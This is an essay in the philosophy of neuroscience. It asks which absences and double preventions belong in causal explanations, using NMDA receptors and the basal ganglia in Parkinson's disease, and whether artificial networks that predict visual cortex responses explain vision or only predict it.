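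Modellers needed the steeper curves to get an all-or-none response, so the curves may have reproduced the phenomenon without explaining it. Spillover would explain why real neurons respond reliably even though the block varies from cell to cell. But the evidence for its role comes from simulations, so the spillover account is so far a how-possibly model.

Stability comes in degrees, so it can't settle whether double prevention is causation, but it does explain why the dispute looks different in biology than in a philosopher's story about pilots. Biological double preventions are often parts of systems that evolved to work under varying conditions, and people who want to predict or control something have good reason to care about dependences that hold under those conditions.

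### Lombrozo's experiments

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested when people are willing to call a double preventer a cause. Participants in *Causal-explanatory pluralism* (2010) read about events involving people, artefacts or biological traits. In some versions the earlier event was physically connected to the outcome, and in others the outcome depended on that event only through double prevention. Lombrozo also varied whether participants had reason to see the outcome as the result of an intention or a function.

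When people thought about an outcome in terms of a purpose, they judged causes mostly by dependence and gave relatively little weight to physical connection, but they also gave weight to the connection when they thought of the outcome as something that just happened. Woodward thinks this supports his view, because intentions and functions tend to make a dependence more stable. For example, someone who means to bring about a result will usually try another way if the first one fails.

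These results weaken Dowe's appeal to a feeling of difference. If people have the feeling about accidents but much less about functions, it is poor evidence that double prevention as such is second-rate causation. The results don't show that Dowe is wrong about causation itself, since he could say that thinking about purposes leads people to overlook a real distinction. They also don't explain why purposes matter. Woodward's explanation in terms of stability is plausible, but testing it would require varying stability and purpose separately.

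Physiologists usually say that the magnesium block's function is to make the receptor a coincidence detector, which responds when glutamate and depolarisation occur together. Given Lombrozo's findings, we should expect people who know this to call depolarisation a cause without hesitation.

### What a neuroscientist should include

Under a very strict demand for production, an explanation would include only what pushes calcium into the cell. It would mention the open pore, the concentration difference and the voltage that attracts calcium. It would leave out the magnesium, which is not in the pore when calcium enters, and would mention depolarisation only as something that weakens the push. The same explanation would apply to a channel that magnesium never blocks, so it could not explain why glutamate alone lets in so little calcium at rest.

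The philosophers discussed here disagree about how to classify items such as the magnesium block, but none of them would remove such items from the explanation. Dowe would include the block and depolarisation as quasi-causes, Glennan would include them as relevant to the effect, and Beebee would include the absence of magnesium as information about the causal history. Woodward, Craver, and Psillos and Ioannidis would simply call them causes.

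Reiss goes further and argues that explanation comes before causation. He holds that a causal claim is true because of the explanations in which people use it, and that an explanation succeeds if it resolves somebody's puzzle and enables them to make useful inferences. Depolarisation counts as a cause because it is a good answer for anyone who wonders why glutamate lets in calcium at one time and not at another. This view makes the dispute about physical connections irrelevant to neuroscience, but it leaves unclear why inferences about magnesium are so successful. Reiss thinks someone who asks for a further explanation of that success is "asking one question too many". Most neuroscientists would answer that the inferences succeed because magnesium really does block the pore, and did so before anyone asked about it.

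The distinction between production and double prevention still matters for what a neuroscientist writes. Depolarisation increases calcium entry by removing the magnesium block, but it also weakens the force that drives calcium into the cell. Once the voltage is well above zero, most of the magnesium has gone, so further depolarisation mainly weakens that force and less calcium enters. Someone who read only that depolarisation increases calcium entry might think that it drives the calcium in, and would then expect a stronger depolarisation always to bring in more. The explanation should therefore state both what removes the block and what moves the calcium.

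## Dopamine loss and the basal ganglia: which absences belong in an explanation?

People with Parkinson's disease lose the neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain, and their movements become slower and take longer to start. The usual explanation is that dopamine is missing. But an untreated patient also lacks every drug and device that would have restored movement, and an explanation that listed all of these would be useless. Even someone who accepts that absences can be causes needs a way to decide which ones to include.

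### The direct and indirect pathways

The striatum belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help control voluntary movement. Signals leave the basal ganglia through output neurons in the internal globus pallidus and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. These neurons fire steadily even when an animal is still and inhibit the thalamus, which would otherwise excite the motor areas of the cortex.

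*Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* (2021) describes two routes by which the striatum affects the output neurons. In the direct pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the output neurons. When these striatal neurons fire, the output neurons pause, which allows the thalamus to fire. In the indirect pathway, a different set of striatal neurons inhibits the external globus pallidus. The external globus pallidus normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output neurons. Activity in this pathway therefore makes the output neurons fire more, and they inhibit the thalamus more.

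Counting the inhibitory links in each pathway shows whether it promotes or suppresses movement. The direct pathway has two between the striatum and the thalamus, which cancel out, so it promotes movement by disinhibition. The indirect pathway has three, so it suppresses movement. Dopamine excites the striatal neurons of the direct pathway, which mostly have D1 receptors, and inhibits those of the indirect pathway, which mostly have D2 receptors. This inhibition adds a fourth inhibitory link to the indirect pathway, so dopamine should promote movement through both pathways.

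Without dopamine, the direct pathway becomes less active and the indirect pathway more active, so the output neurons inhibit the thalamus too much. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a 2026 review, still explains the slowness of Parkinson's disease in this way. On this account, the missing dopamine causes a loss of movement by making a double prevention fail.

In the 1980s Gilles Chevalier and Jean-Michel Deniau demonstrated disinhibition in anaesthetised rats. When they made striatal neurons fire by injecting a little glutamate, the output neurons in the substantia nigra fell silent. While these output neurons were silent, cells in the thalamus and in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps direct the eyes and head, fired vigorously. Striatal neurons are inhibitory, so they could not have excited these cells directly. Something else, such as input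 from the cortex, has to supply the excitation, just as the concentration difference drives calcium through an unblocked NMDA receptor.

### Stimulating each pathway in mice

These recordings came from anaesthetised rats, so they could not show how the pathways affect behaviour. Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*, tested this in awake mice. They injected a virus that made striatal neurons produce a light-sensitive channel, and used two strains of mice so that in each strain only the neurons of one pathway produced it. They could then excite either pathway by shining a laser into the striatum through an optical fibre.

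Recordings under anaesthetic agreed with the model. Stimulating the direct pathway affected eight of ten output neurons and cut their firing to about 9% of its usual rate. Stimulating the indirect pathway affected only four of eleven and raised their firing to 162% of its usual rate. Stimulating the direct pathway made nine awake mice freeze less and start walking more often, though they walked no faster. Stimulating the indirect pathway made eight awake mice freeze more, start walking less often and move more slowly. The light had no effect on control mice that lacked the channel.

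Kravitz and colleagues then injected a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres in the same part of the striatum. The ten mice moved slowly and froze often. When the laser excited their direct pathway, their movement returned to its pre-injection level, although the dopamine was still missing.

This is strong evidence that the direct pathway makes a difference to movement. It is weaker evidence that an underactive direct pathway had slowed the mice, because the same stimulation also makes healthy mice move more. Di Bisceglie Caballero, Ces and colleagues (2023), in *Optogenetic Globus Pallidus Stimulation Improves Motor Deficits*, avoided this problem by using light too weak to affect normal mice. They excited a different part of the circuit, the external globus pallidus, and the weak light still improved the movement of mice without dopamine.

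Kravitz and colleagues also failed to confirm one step of the model. When they gave drugs that activate D1 or D2 receptors, the striatal neurons they had identified showed no consistent change. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the account of what the pathways do than for the account of how dopamine controls them. *Treating Parkinson's Disease By Solving the Mysteries of Movement*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study that may help fill this gap. In slices from mice without dopamine, the connections from the thalamus to direct-pathway neurons had weakened, while those to indirect-pathway neurons had not. Inhibiting the thalamic fibres in living mice reversed the problems with movement.

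### Both pathways are active when movement starts

In 2013 Cui, Jun and colleagues, in *Concurrent activation of striatal direct and indirect pathways during action initiation*, found that the direct and indirect pathways are active together, which they should not be if one means "go" and the other "stop". According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, activity in both pathways rose up to half a second before mice began to move, and rose more on the side of the brain opposite the direction of movement.

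The main response has been to change what the indirect pathway is supposed to suppress. Friend and Kravitz (2014), in *Working together*, support a model in which the direct pathway promotes the wanted action and the indirect pathway suppresses its competitors. Both pathways should then become active when a mouse turns left, because it must also suppress turning right. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* favours another possibility, that both pathways respond to the same planned action. Single fibres from the cortex contact striatal neurons of both pathways, and the balance between the pathways could reflect what counts for and against the action.

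The 2010 experiment can't distinguish between "go and stop" and "select and suppress". The laser excited neurons of the indirect pathway regardless of which action they were involved in. If each neuron suppresses some competing action, exciting many at once should suppress nearly every action, and the mouse should freeze. Both models therefore predict what Kravitz and colleagues saw, much as both accounts of CaMKII predicted that the T286A mice would have no LTP.

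More detailed recordings show that the pathways are not always active together. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors*, a historical review from 2023, describes mice that had learned to press a lever four times with increasing speed. Neurons of both pathways responded at the start and end of the sequence. In between, some direct-pathway neurons stayed active while some indirect-pathway neurons fell quiet. Tecuapetla, Jin and colleagues found in *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* that mice need both pathways to start and carry out learned actions smoothly, which would be unexpected if the indirect pathway were simply a brake. *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions* (2025) combines these results, describing the pathways as active together when a sequence begins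 and largely separate while it continues. It also reports that the cortex connects to them asymmetrically.

The output neurons are also less uniform than the model implies. *Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons* (2013) found that stimulating either pathway excited some output neurons and inhibited others. But the direct pathway's ability to start movement depended on the neurons it inhibited, so disinhibition is still the step that releases movement. These revisions mostly concern healthy action. The classical model is now best regarded as a mechanism sketch that gets the direction of the main effects right but gives too little detail about which neurons are active when.

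### The problem of too many causes

Woodward's test counts missing dopamine as a cause of the patient's slowness, because restoring the dopamine would restore movement. It also counts the absence of levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, and, given the laser experiment, the absence of light in the striatum. Neuroscience News' *Neuronal Targets That Restore Movement in Model of Parkinson's Disease Discovered* reports that making one group of pallidal neurons more active than another restored movement in mice without dopamine, and that the effect lasted for hours after the stimulation stopped. The lack of that difference in activity is therefore also a cause by Woodward's test.

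A toy model makes the problem plain. Let M be 1 if someone moves normally and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if their dopamine neurons work, L be 1 if they take levodopa, and S be 1 if somebody stimulates their direct pathway. Suppose that any of these is enough:

M = max(D, L, S)

An untreated patient has D = L = S = 0, so M is 0. Changing any one of the three to 1 changes M to 1, so each of these zeros is a cause of M being 0. Every remedy that somebody invents, or could invent, adds another term to the equation and another absence to the list of causes.

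The example of the unwatered house plant raised the same problem, which Beebee (2004) extends. In her version, Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and they die. The orchids would also have lived if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail, but few people would say that the cow's absence killed them.

The absence of dopamine can't be singled out on the grounds that dopamine is real and its effects are well established, because the same is true of the laser light. Kravitz and colleagues directly tested the light's effect by switching the laser on and off while the dopamine stayed missing. Better evidence about what makes a difference will not shorten the list, because everything on the list does make a difference.

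### Barros's contrasts

Craver and Kaplan used contrasts to decide which details are relevant. Benjamin Barros had already proposed in 2013 using them to decide which absences are relevant. On his proposal, we ask why a patient moves slowly rather than doing something else, and include only what makes the difference between the two. He thinks negative causes belong in mechanistic explanations, and that the contrast limits how many we include.

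A healthy person has D = 1 and L = S = 0, and so differs from the patient only in D. Neither of them takes levodopa or has a laser in the striatum, so those absences cannot explain why the patient moves slowly and the healthy person doesn't.

We can instead ask why an untreated patient moves more slowly than a treated one, who has L = 1 and D = S = 0. The missing drug explains this difference, and the dead neurons are not part of the explanation because both patients have lost them. The table separates the neurons from the dopamine they supply because the two behave differently in this comparison.

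| What is missing | Patient against healthy person | Untreated against treated patient |
|---|---|---|
| Working dopamine neurons | Include | Leave out, as both lack them |
| Enough dopamine in the striatum | Include | Include |
| Levodopa | Leave out, as both lack it | Include |
| Light on the direct pathway | Leave out, as both lack it | Leave out, as both lack it |

The shortage of dopamine appears in both columns because levodopa works by relieving it. The two explanations give different causes for the shortage but the same effects on the pathways. If we compared the lesioned mice with the laser on and off, the explanation would omit dopamine and begin with the firing of direct-pathway neurons.

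Barros's method still needs Woodward's test. Contrasting the two cases removes the absences they share, but it leaves differences that have no effect, which the test removes. For example, the patient may wear glasses and the healthy person may not, but taking the glasses off would not help the patient walk.

Barros also sorted negative causes into kinds. According to *A weakened mechanism is still a mechanism* (Mebius, 2014), he divided absences into missing background conditions and missing parts. A match-striking machine will not light a match in a box of pure nitrogen because there is no oxygen, a background condition. A gun may not fire if someone has removed a spring, which is a part. In both cases, the absence explains why the mechanism fails, with a working mechanism as the baseline.

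Dopamine could go under either heading. If striatal neurons carry the commands and their response depends on dopamine, then dopamine resembles the oxygen. But the neurons that release dopamine are usually counted as parts of the basal ganglia, and their death resembles the loss of the spring. The choice doesn't affect the table. Mebius's list of negative causes also includes preventions and disconnections, and the basal ganglia have both. The output neurons prevent the thalamus from firing, and the direct pathway interrupts that prevention, which is what Schaffer means by a disconnection.

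The method has a gap that is easy to miss when comparing two people. Suppose a neurologist asks why one patient is standing still rather than walking. The question contrasts two outcomes but doesn't specify how the patient would have come to be walking. She might have had healthy neurons, taken a tablet, or had an electrode in her brain, and if all of these remain open, every missing remedy is again a candidate for the explanation. A contrast excludes them only if it specifies the alternative situation as well as the alternative outcome. Barros's working mechanism does specify the situation, but somebody has to decide what counts as working.

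### Absences that weaken or strengthen a mechanism

Mebius objects that Barros treats absences as causes of failure, when many of them only weaken a mechanism. "Failure" suggests that the mechanism has stopped. In Parkinson's disease the dopamine shortage grows over years, and the patient's abilities decline with it. Mebius uses memory as his example, but movement would work at least as well. Even the mice that had lost nearly all the dopamine in part of the striatum still walked, only less often. Mebius suspects that weakening is more common in biology than failure. He points out that far more people have type 2 diabetes, which he describes as a shortage of insulin, than type 1, in which the body makes none.

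An absence can also make a mechanism work better. Mebius mentions antidepressants that block the removal of serotonin from synapses, leaving more of it for the receiving cell. In a more striking example, surgeons can treat Parkinson's disease by destroying tissue in the indirect pathway of the basal ganglia. *Neurons under genetic control* (2020) notes that the classical model predicts a benefit from silencing the subthalamic nucleus, because the nucleus is overactive and drives the output neurons too hard. After the surgery, the patient lacks part of the circuit that the loss of dopamine had disturbed, as well as dopamine itself, and this second loss improves her movement.

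Mebius is right about the word "failure", but his objection doesn't undermine the contrasts. We can still ask why a patient takes four seconds to stand up rather than two, and cite how much dopamine she has rather than whether she has any. We can also ask why she moves better after the operation than before, and cite the missing tissue. In the toy model, this only requires replacing the zeros and ones with quantities. Mebius himself wants to keep Barros's use of baselines.

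His further question, how weak a mechanism can get before it becomes a different one, is harder. A normal heart beats 60 to 100 times a minute, and it would be odd to say that its mechanism breaks at 101. Parkinson's disease raises the same difficulty, since people usually notice no symptoms until they have lost a large share of their dopamine neurons. But the contrast requires only two cases that differ in how they move, not a line between working and broken mechanisms. If someone with a modest loss moves just like a person with none, there is no difference in movement to explain.

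### Norms of normal function

Many philosophers would choose the absences differently. They say dopamine differs from a laser because a striatum is supposed to have dopamine. Beebee formulates a view of this kind, although she rejects it. On this view, an absence causes an effect if the effect would not have happened without the absence and the absence is either abnormal or violates a moral, legal or other norm. Flora normally waters the orchids and the cow does not, so Flora's omission is a cause and the cow's is not.

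In Sarah McGrath's slightly different version (2005), as stated in Vaassen's *Absence and Abnormality* (2022), an absence causes an effect if the effect depends on the absence and the missing thing would normally have prevented the effect. McGrath's standards for what is normal include norms of proper functioning, so an alarm clock's failure to ring can cause someone to be late. Dopamine normally prevents immobility and lasers do not, so this version gives the right answer for both the patient and the healthy person.

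Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain why people might think this way. Statistical and evaluative norms influence which alternatives people consider, and those alternatives influence what they call a cause. In one experiment, participants read that a professor and an administrative assistant had each taken a pen from a receptionist's desk, which left none for her. Only the assistant was allowed to take one. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.2 on average, and they tended to disagree that the assistant caused it. *Cause and Norm* suggests that such judgments are useful because they pick out what we should change to prevent the problem in future.

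That works for pens but less well for medicine. In a patient with Parkinson's disease, the abnormality is the death of her dopamine neurons. Nobody can yet reliably replace them, so doctors change something else, such as how much levodopa she takes. This doesn't refute Hitchcock and Knobe, who claim only that norms tend to pick out good targets for intervention, but it means that a neurologist cannot rely on what is abnormal to decide what to change.

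Healthy movement is a more serious difficulty. When a healthy animal starts to walk, some of its output neurons pause, and this absence of firing is normal. If only abnormal absences can be causes, as some of McGrath's readers have concluded, then the pause does not cause the thalamus to fire, and the direct pathway loses its central step. Vaassen makes the same objection with a revolver, in which pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back the hammer. The catch's absence is normal, because the catch is supposed to move, yet that absence lets the gun fire.

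McGrath's own version handles this example, because steady firing by the output neurons normally prevents movement. But Vaassen describes a second revolver, whose trigger both cocks and releases the hammer. The catch could stop this gun from firing only if it jammed, so it does not normally prevent firing, and McGrath's condition wrongly implies that releasing the catch does not cause the gun to fire. Explaining by contrast works for both guns and for the basal ganglia. The output neurons pause when the thalamus fires but not when it is silent. This pause makes a difference, so it belongs in the explanation whether or not it is normal.

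Beebee rejects norms because she thinks facts about causation should not depend on human standards, or vary from one standard to another. Levodopa illustrates her worry. Doctors began to use it widely in the late 1960s, and since then it has been normal for a tablet to prevent immobility. On McGrath's view, the lack of levodopa would have become a cause of immobility at about that time, although nothing had changed in the brains of untreated patients. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms affect people's judgments about causes, but argues that the experiments fit better with an account of causation that leaves norms out.

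### Does the choice of contrast make explanation subjective?

Barros seems open to a similar complaint, because different people will choose different contrasts. A pathologist may ask why a woman has Parkinson's disease when her sister does not, and cite dead neurons. A doctor on the ward may ask why the same woman is much stiffer today than yesterday, and cite the tablets she missed.

Their answers are compatible because they asked different questions. Each answer still depends on facts about the patient, such as whether levodopa was present yesterday but missing today, and whether it affects her movement. If she had missed vitamin tablets instead, their absence wouldn't explain her stiffness, whatever the doctor preferred. Similarly, investigators in a drug trial choose to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but that choice doesn't make the result a matter of opinion.

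Norms do influence which contrasts people think are worth asking about. "Healthy" is a norm, and it can be vague. Everyone loses some dopamine neurons with age, so an eighty-year-old may look normal compared with other people her age but ill compared with people of twenty. Stating the contrast at least makes the standard explicit. Once the comparison group is specified, the effect of the lost neurons no longer depends on standards.

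Beebee holds that "the orchids died because the cow didn't water them" is a true explanation, but not an adequate one in most conversations. By the same reasoning, it would be true that the patient is slow because nobody is shining a laser into her striatum. This keeps human interests out of the truth of explanations, as Beebee wants, but it leaves a neuroscientist to choose among endless true explanations with only a sense of what the listener wants to know. On Barros's view, the missing laser is a wrong answer to why the patient moves more slowly than her sister, because her sister has no laser either. Barros's view gives a better rule for deciding what to put in a model of the disease, since another researcher can check the answer without knowing who asked the question or why.

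## Artificial networks that predict the visual cortex

Neuroscientists can draw the main connections of the basal ganglia and mark which ones inhibit. They have no comparable diagram of the brain areas that recognise objects, but since 2014 they have been able to use artificial neural networks to predict much of how the neurons there respond. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether such a network explains vision or only predicts these responses.

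Most of these networks model the ventral stream, a series of areas in the cortex. Signals from the eyes arrive at V1, where many neurons respond to edges at particular angles. The signals then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond mainly to one kind of object, such as faces or chairs.

### How researchers score a network

Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a trained network. For each image x, they record how strongly a neuron fires, and they note the activations u₁(x), u₂(x) and so on in one layer of the network. They then find the weights that best reproduce the neuron's responses:

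predicted response = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + b

Training has already determined how the units respond to each image, so only the a's and b depend on the neural recordings. An equation with hundreds of weights can, by chance, match the recorded responses to the images used to fit it, so researchers test it on new images.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 for chairs and 1 for faces, and the fitted values are a = 4 and b = 3. The table compares the resulting predictions with the number of spikes recorded for four new images.

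| New image | Recorded | Predicted | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chair | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Second chair | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| First face | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Second face | 8 | 7 | 1 | 9 |

The squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances to 20, so the prediction explains all but 4/20 of the variance, or 80%. Neurons respond differently to the same image on different occasions, and no model can predict this noise from the image. If a tenth of the variance were noise, the model would have explained 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, of the explainable variance.

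The unit in this example only distinguishes faces from chairs, so it cannot predict any difference between one face and another. It still scores 80%, because most of the variation in these four images is between the categories. A score therefore depends on the choice of images as well as on the network.

### Networks trained to recognise objects

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories against an unrelated background, and the objects varied widely in position, size and angle.

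They began by testing thousands of small networks on these images. The networks that were better at categorising the objects were also better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 for networks with random settings. It was 0.78 for networks whose settings were selected by a search procedure to improve categorisation, without using neural data. Categorisation performance was a much better guide to how well a network would predict IT than any single setting was.

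Yamins and colleagues then used different objects and backgrounds to develop a four-layer network. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, almost twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7% in V4, where the best competing model explained 34.1%. For comparison, they considered an imaginary observer who always knows the object's category. This observer predicted IT less well than the network and explained almost nothing in V4, so the network had captured more than the categories.

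The V4 result is more interesting for the question of explanation because the network's middle layers came to resemble the middle of the ventral stream when the whole network had to recognise objects, even though nobody had fitted those layers to that region.

Later comparisons support this correspondence between layers and areas, with exceptions. In 2024, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many visual tasks. V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1 did. In an untrained network, both areas matched the same layer, so the order does not come from the architecture alone. But the areas also matched the same layer after training on some simple tasks, such as edge detection. For several tasks, the higher layers predicted the neurons about as well as the lower ones.

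### Networks trained on neural recordings

More recent models often learn from neural activity itself. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained the core of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice as they watched videos. To model a new mouse, they kept this core fixed and fitted only the parts that represent the animal's viewpoint, its behaviour and its individual neurons.

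Accuracy here is a correlation corrected for noise, and its square gives a rough figure for explained variance. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse were enough for a median correlation above 0.65, or about 42% of the explainable variance. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to reach this level in every animal. In another mouse, recorded in 14 sessions, the medians ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, or about 34% to 58% of the variance. We can't tell from these figures whether the mouse model is better than the 2014 monkey model, because the animals, areas and stimuli differ.

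The network's success with new kinds of stimuli is more impressive than its scores on ordinary videos. It was trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing dots and drifting striped patches. Wang and colleagues used it to estimate the edge angle each neuron prefers. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median difference between the estimated angle and the angle measured in the mouse was 4 degrees.

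Researchers are still training networks on visual tasks. In 2026, *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* reported that a network trained to predict its own next input matched mouse visual cortex more closely than the other models tested. The network also developed surround suppression, in which a unit responds less when a pattern extends beyond the region that normally excites it. This suppression depended on feedback connections within the network. Until someone shows that the brain's feedback connections do the same job, the network is a how-possibly model, which describes a way the suppression could arise in the brain.

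### Cao and Yamins's revised mapping requirement

The units in these networks do not produce spikes, and a single unit can excite some units and inhibit others, as few real neurons do. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement therefore seems to count against them. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who led the 2014 study, respond to doubts about whether such networks are intelligible and how they relate to the brain. They have proposed a revised requirement called 3M++. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), it explicitly allows for abstraction.

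The revision adds two conditions. A model must perform the task when it receives new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram with boxes labelled V1, V4 and IT fails this condition because it can't recognise anything. The model must also map onto an animal's brain the way one animal's brain maps onto another's. No neuron in one monkey's IT has an exact counterpart in another monkey's, but a weighted sum of several of the other monkey's neurons may predict its responses quite well. Cao and Yamins think that if this is good enough for comparing two monkeys, it is good enough for comparing a monkey with a network.

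This second condition excludes some very accurate models. A huge network with a single hidden layer could in principle label images as well as a deep one, but it would have nothing corresponding to the series of areas. The condition also gives a reasonable target for accuracy. If one monkey's neurons explained 64% of the variance in another's, a network that explained 48% would reach three quarters of the target.

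Cao and Yamins are right that the absence of spikes does not disqualify a network, just as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations could leave out single channels. It is harder to show that the dependencies match. The usual evidence is that each layer's responses are similar to those of a cortical area. To meet the mapping requirement, IT's responses must also depend on V4's in the way that the top layer's depend on those of the layer below it. Two systems could pass through similar patterns of activity and still differ in how each pattern produces the next.

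### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Bowers and co-authors argued in 2022 that a network can score well even if it processes images differently from the brain. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, cite texture bias as the famous example of this. People who see a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin usually call it a cat, but many networks trained on photographs classify it as an elephant. This difference hardly shows in ordinary photographs, because cat-shaped things also have fur.

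A unit in a network can score highly at predicting a neuron's responses even when the two respond to different features. Suppose the neuron responds only to shape and the unit only to texture. If shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 in the photographs, the unit explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in the neuron's responses. Testing on new photographs won't reveal the mistake, since shape and texture are correlated in those too. If experimenters used images in which shape and texture varied independently, the score would fall to zero.

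Yamins and colleagues removed one such correlation by choosing backgrounds at random, so a network could not recognise a boat by the water around it. But the objects had realistic surfaces, so texture could still help a network recognise them.

Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, think this kind of evidence counts against particular models and questions, not against networks in general. A network that relies on texture is a poor explanation of how people recognise a cat, but could still contain a good account of how V1 responds to edges. They recommend asking how much we can learn from a given network about a given phenomenon. They think the question of whether the networks explain the ventral stream is badly posed, and they take no position on it.

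Part of the disagreement comes from confusing different questions. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, distinguish problems about what a phenomenon is, how it comes about and why it is that way. Yamins and colleagues addressed a "why" question when they suggested that evolution and development had shaped IT for recognising objects. Their evidence was that networks became more like IT as they became better at recognition. They changed the goal of the search and observed the effect on the match, which is a kind of difference-making. This can support their suggestion even if the network relies on different features from the brain. But other goals, such as predicting the next input, also produce networks that resemble visual cortex, so a good match does not single out one goal. Wang and colleagues' network learned directly from the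 neurons, so its accuracy does not offer a comparable answer to why those neurons respond as they do.

### Accuracy and understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists gain accuracy from these networks but lose understanding. The standard older model of V1 treats neurons as filters for edges at particular angles. It is less accurate than the best networks, but someone who knows it can predict without calculation that tilting a bar away from a neuron's preferred angle will make the neuron fire less. Nobody can make a similar prediction about a neuron in IT by looking through the weights of a large network.

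Chirimuuta's wider view makes it less pressing to decide which model is correct. According to *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted* in the BJPS Review of Books, she regards the frameworks of neuroscience as different simplifying assumptions, none intrinsically more realistic than the others. On this view, a network's success would not show that the visual cortex really is a network of that kind.

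Cao and Yamins reply that a system is intelligible when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. We might understand a network by knowing its architecture and the task it learned, even if we can't describe what each unit does. Craver and Kaplan go further and separate explanation from understanding altogether. On their view, a model could explain the visual cortex even if people barely understood the model. This fits the idea that explanations describe mechanisms, but it would leave a neuroscientist with an explanation she could use only by running a program.

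An experiment on planetary orbits shows why the loss of understanding matters. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on millions of simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, those forces implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. Someone who understood the simulation would have used one law throughout. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, draw the lesson that interpreting a model is different from interpreting the world. So even a complete account of how a network predicts a neuron's responses would not explain the neuron without separate evidence that the two work alike.

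The trade-off is probably not a strict law. Researchers can use a network to find simple facts that people understand, as Wang and colleagues did when they estimated the preferred angles. Some modellers also look for smaller networks. In 2025, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* modelled V1 with networks of only two layers, fitted to recordings of neural responses to natural images in six mice. IT is likely to be harder to model this simply, because its neurons combine many more features.

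Other researchers think prediction is a legitimate aim in its own right. Levenstein and colleagues treat theories as tools for solving problems, and judge scientific progress partly by how well people can predict and control things. Prediction can also be useful when further experiments are impossible, whether or not the model explains anything. For the MICrONS project, researchers later sliced the visual cortex of the mouse recorded in 14 sessions and mapped its connections under an electron microscope. They can no longer show that mouse new videos, but they can use the model to calculate how its neurons would probably have responded.

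### Designing images to control neurons

Craver prefers explanatory models because they give people control under more conditions. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo in effect tested this by using a predictive network to design images that would drive chosen neurons in a monkey's V4.

The method works because one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the network's prediction. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the predicted response of the chosen neuron. The experimenters then show the resulting image to the animal. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* restated in 2026 an old problem that this method helps with. To discover what a visual area responds to, researchers need the right stimulus, but identifying that stimulus requires already knowing what the area responds to. The network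 helps because researchers can try far more images on it than they could show to an animal.

This success is a difficulty for Craver because the designed images look unlike ordinary photographs. Bashivan and colleagues' network and Wang and colleagues' mouse model both worked for images of a new kind, although neither success required showing that the network's parts correspond to the brain's. A defender of Craver could reply that the networks succeed because they have captured some of the mechanism. That may be true, but controlling the responses doesn't show it, because designing an image requires knowing only how responses depend on images.

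This relation is causal, because showing an image is an intervention on the input and the neuron's response depends on that input. The experiment does not show how the steps between the image and the response depend on one another.

A network can predict a neuron's responses perfectly even if the two work by different mechanisms. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how closely an image resembles a face. In a network, one unit has activation s and excites an output unit, whose activation is also s. In an imaginary brain, a neuron receives a constant excitation of 1, and an inhibitory cell that fires at 1 − s subtracts from it, so the neuron's response is 1 − (1 − s) = s. Faces excite this neuron by disinhibition, but it responds to every image exactly as the output unit does. The network would explain 100% of the variance in the neuron's responses, and an image designed to make s equal to 1 would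 drive both the neuron and the output unit to their maximum.

If someone silences the part in the middle, the network's output falls to 0 for every image, whereas the neuron's response rises to 1. Someone who relied on the network to choose a drug or a place to stimulate would get the opposite of what they wanted, even though images chosen with the network had controlled the neuron perfectly.

According to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023), the best evidence of understanding a system is being able to change its parts so that it produces one output instead of another. Silencing a part tests this ability. When such changes are impossible, van Bree accepts predictions instead, provided they are based on the parts responsible for the output.

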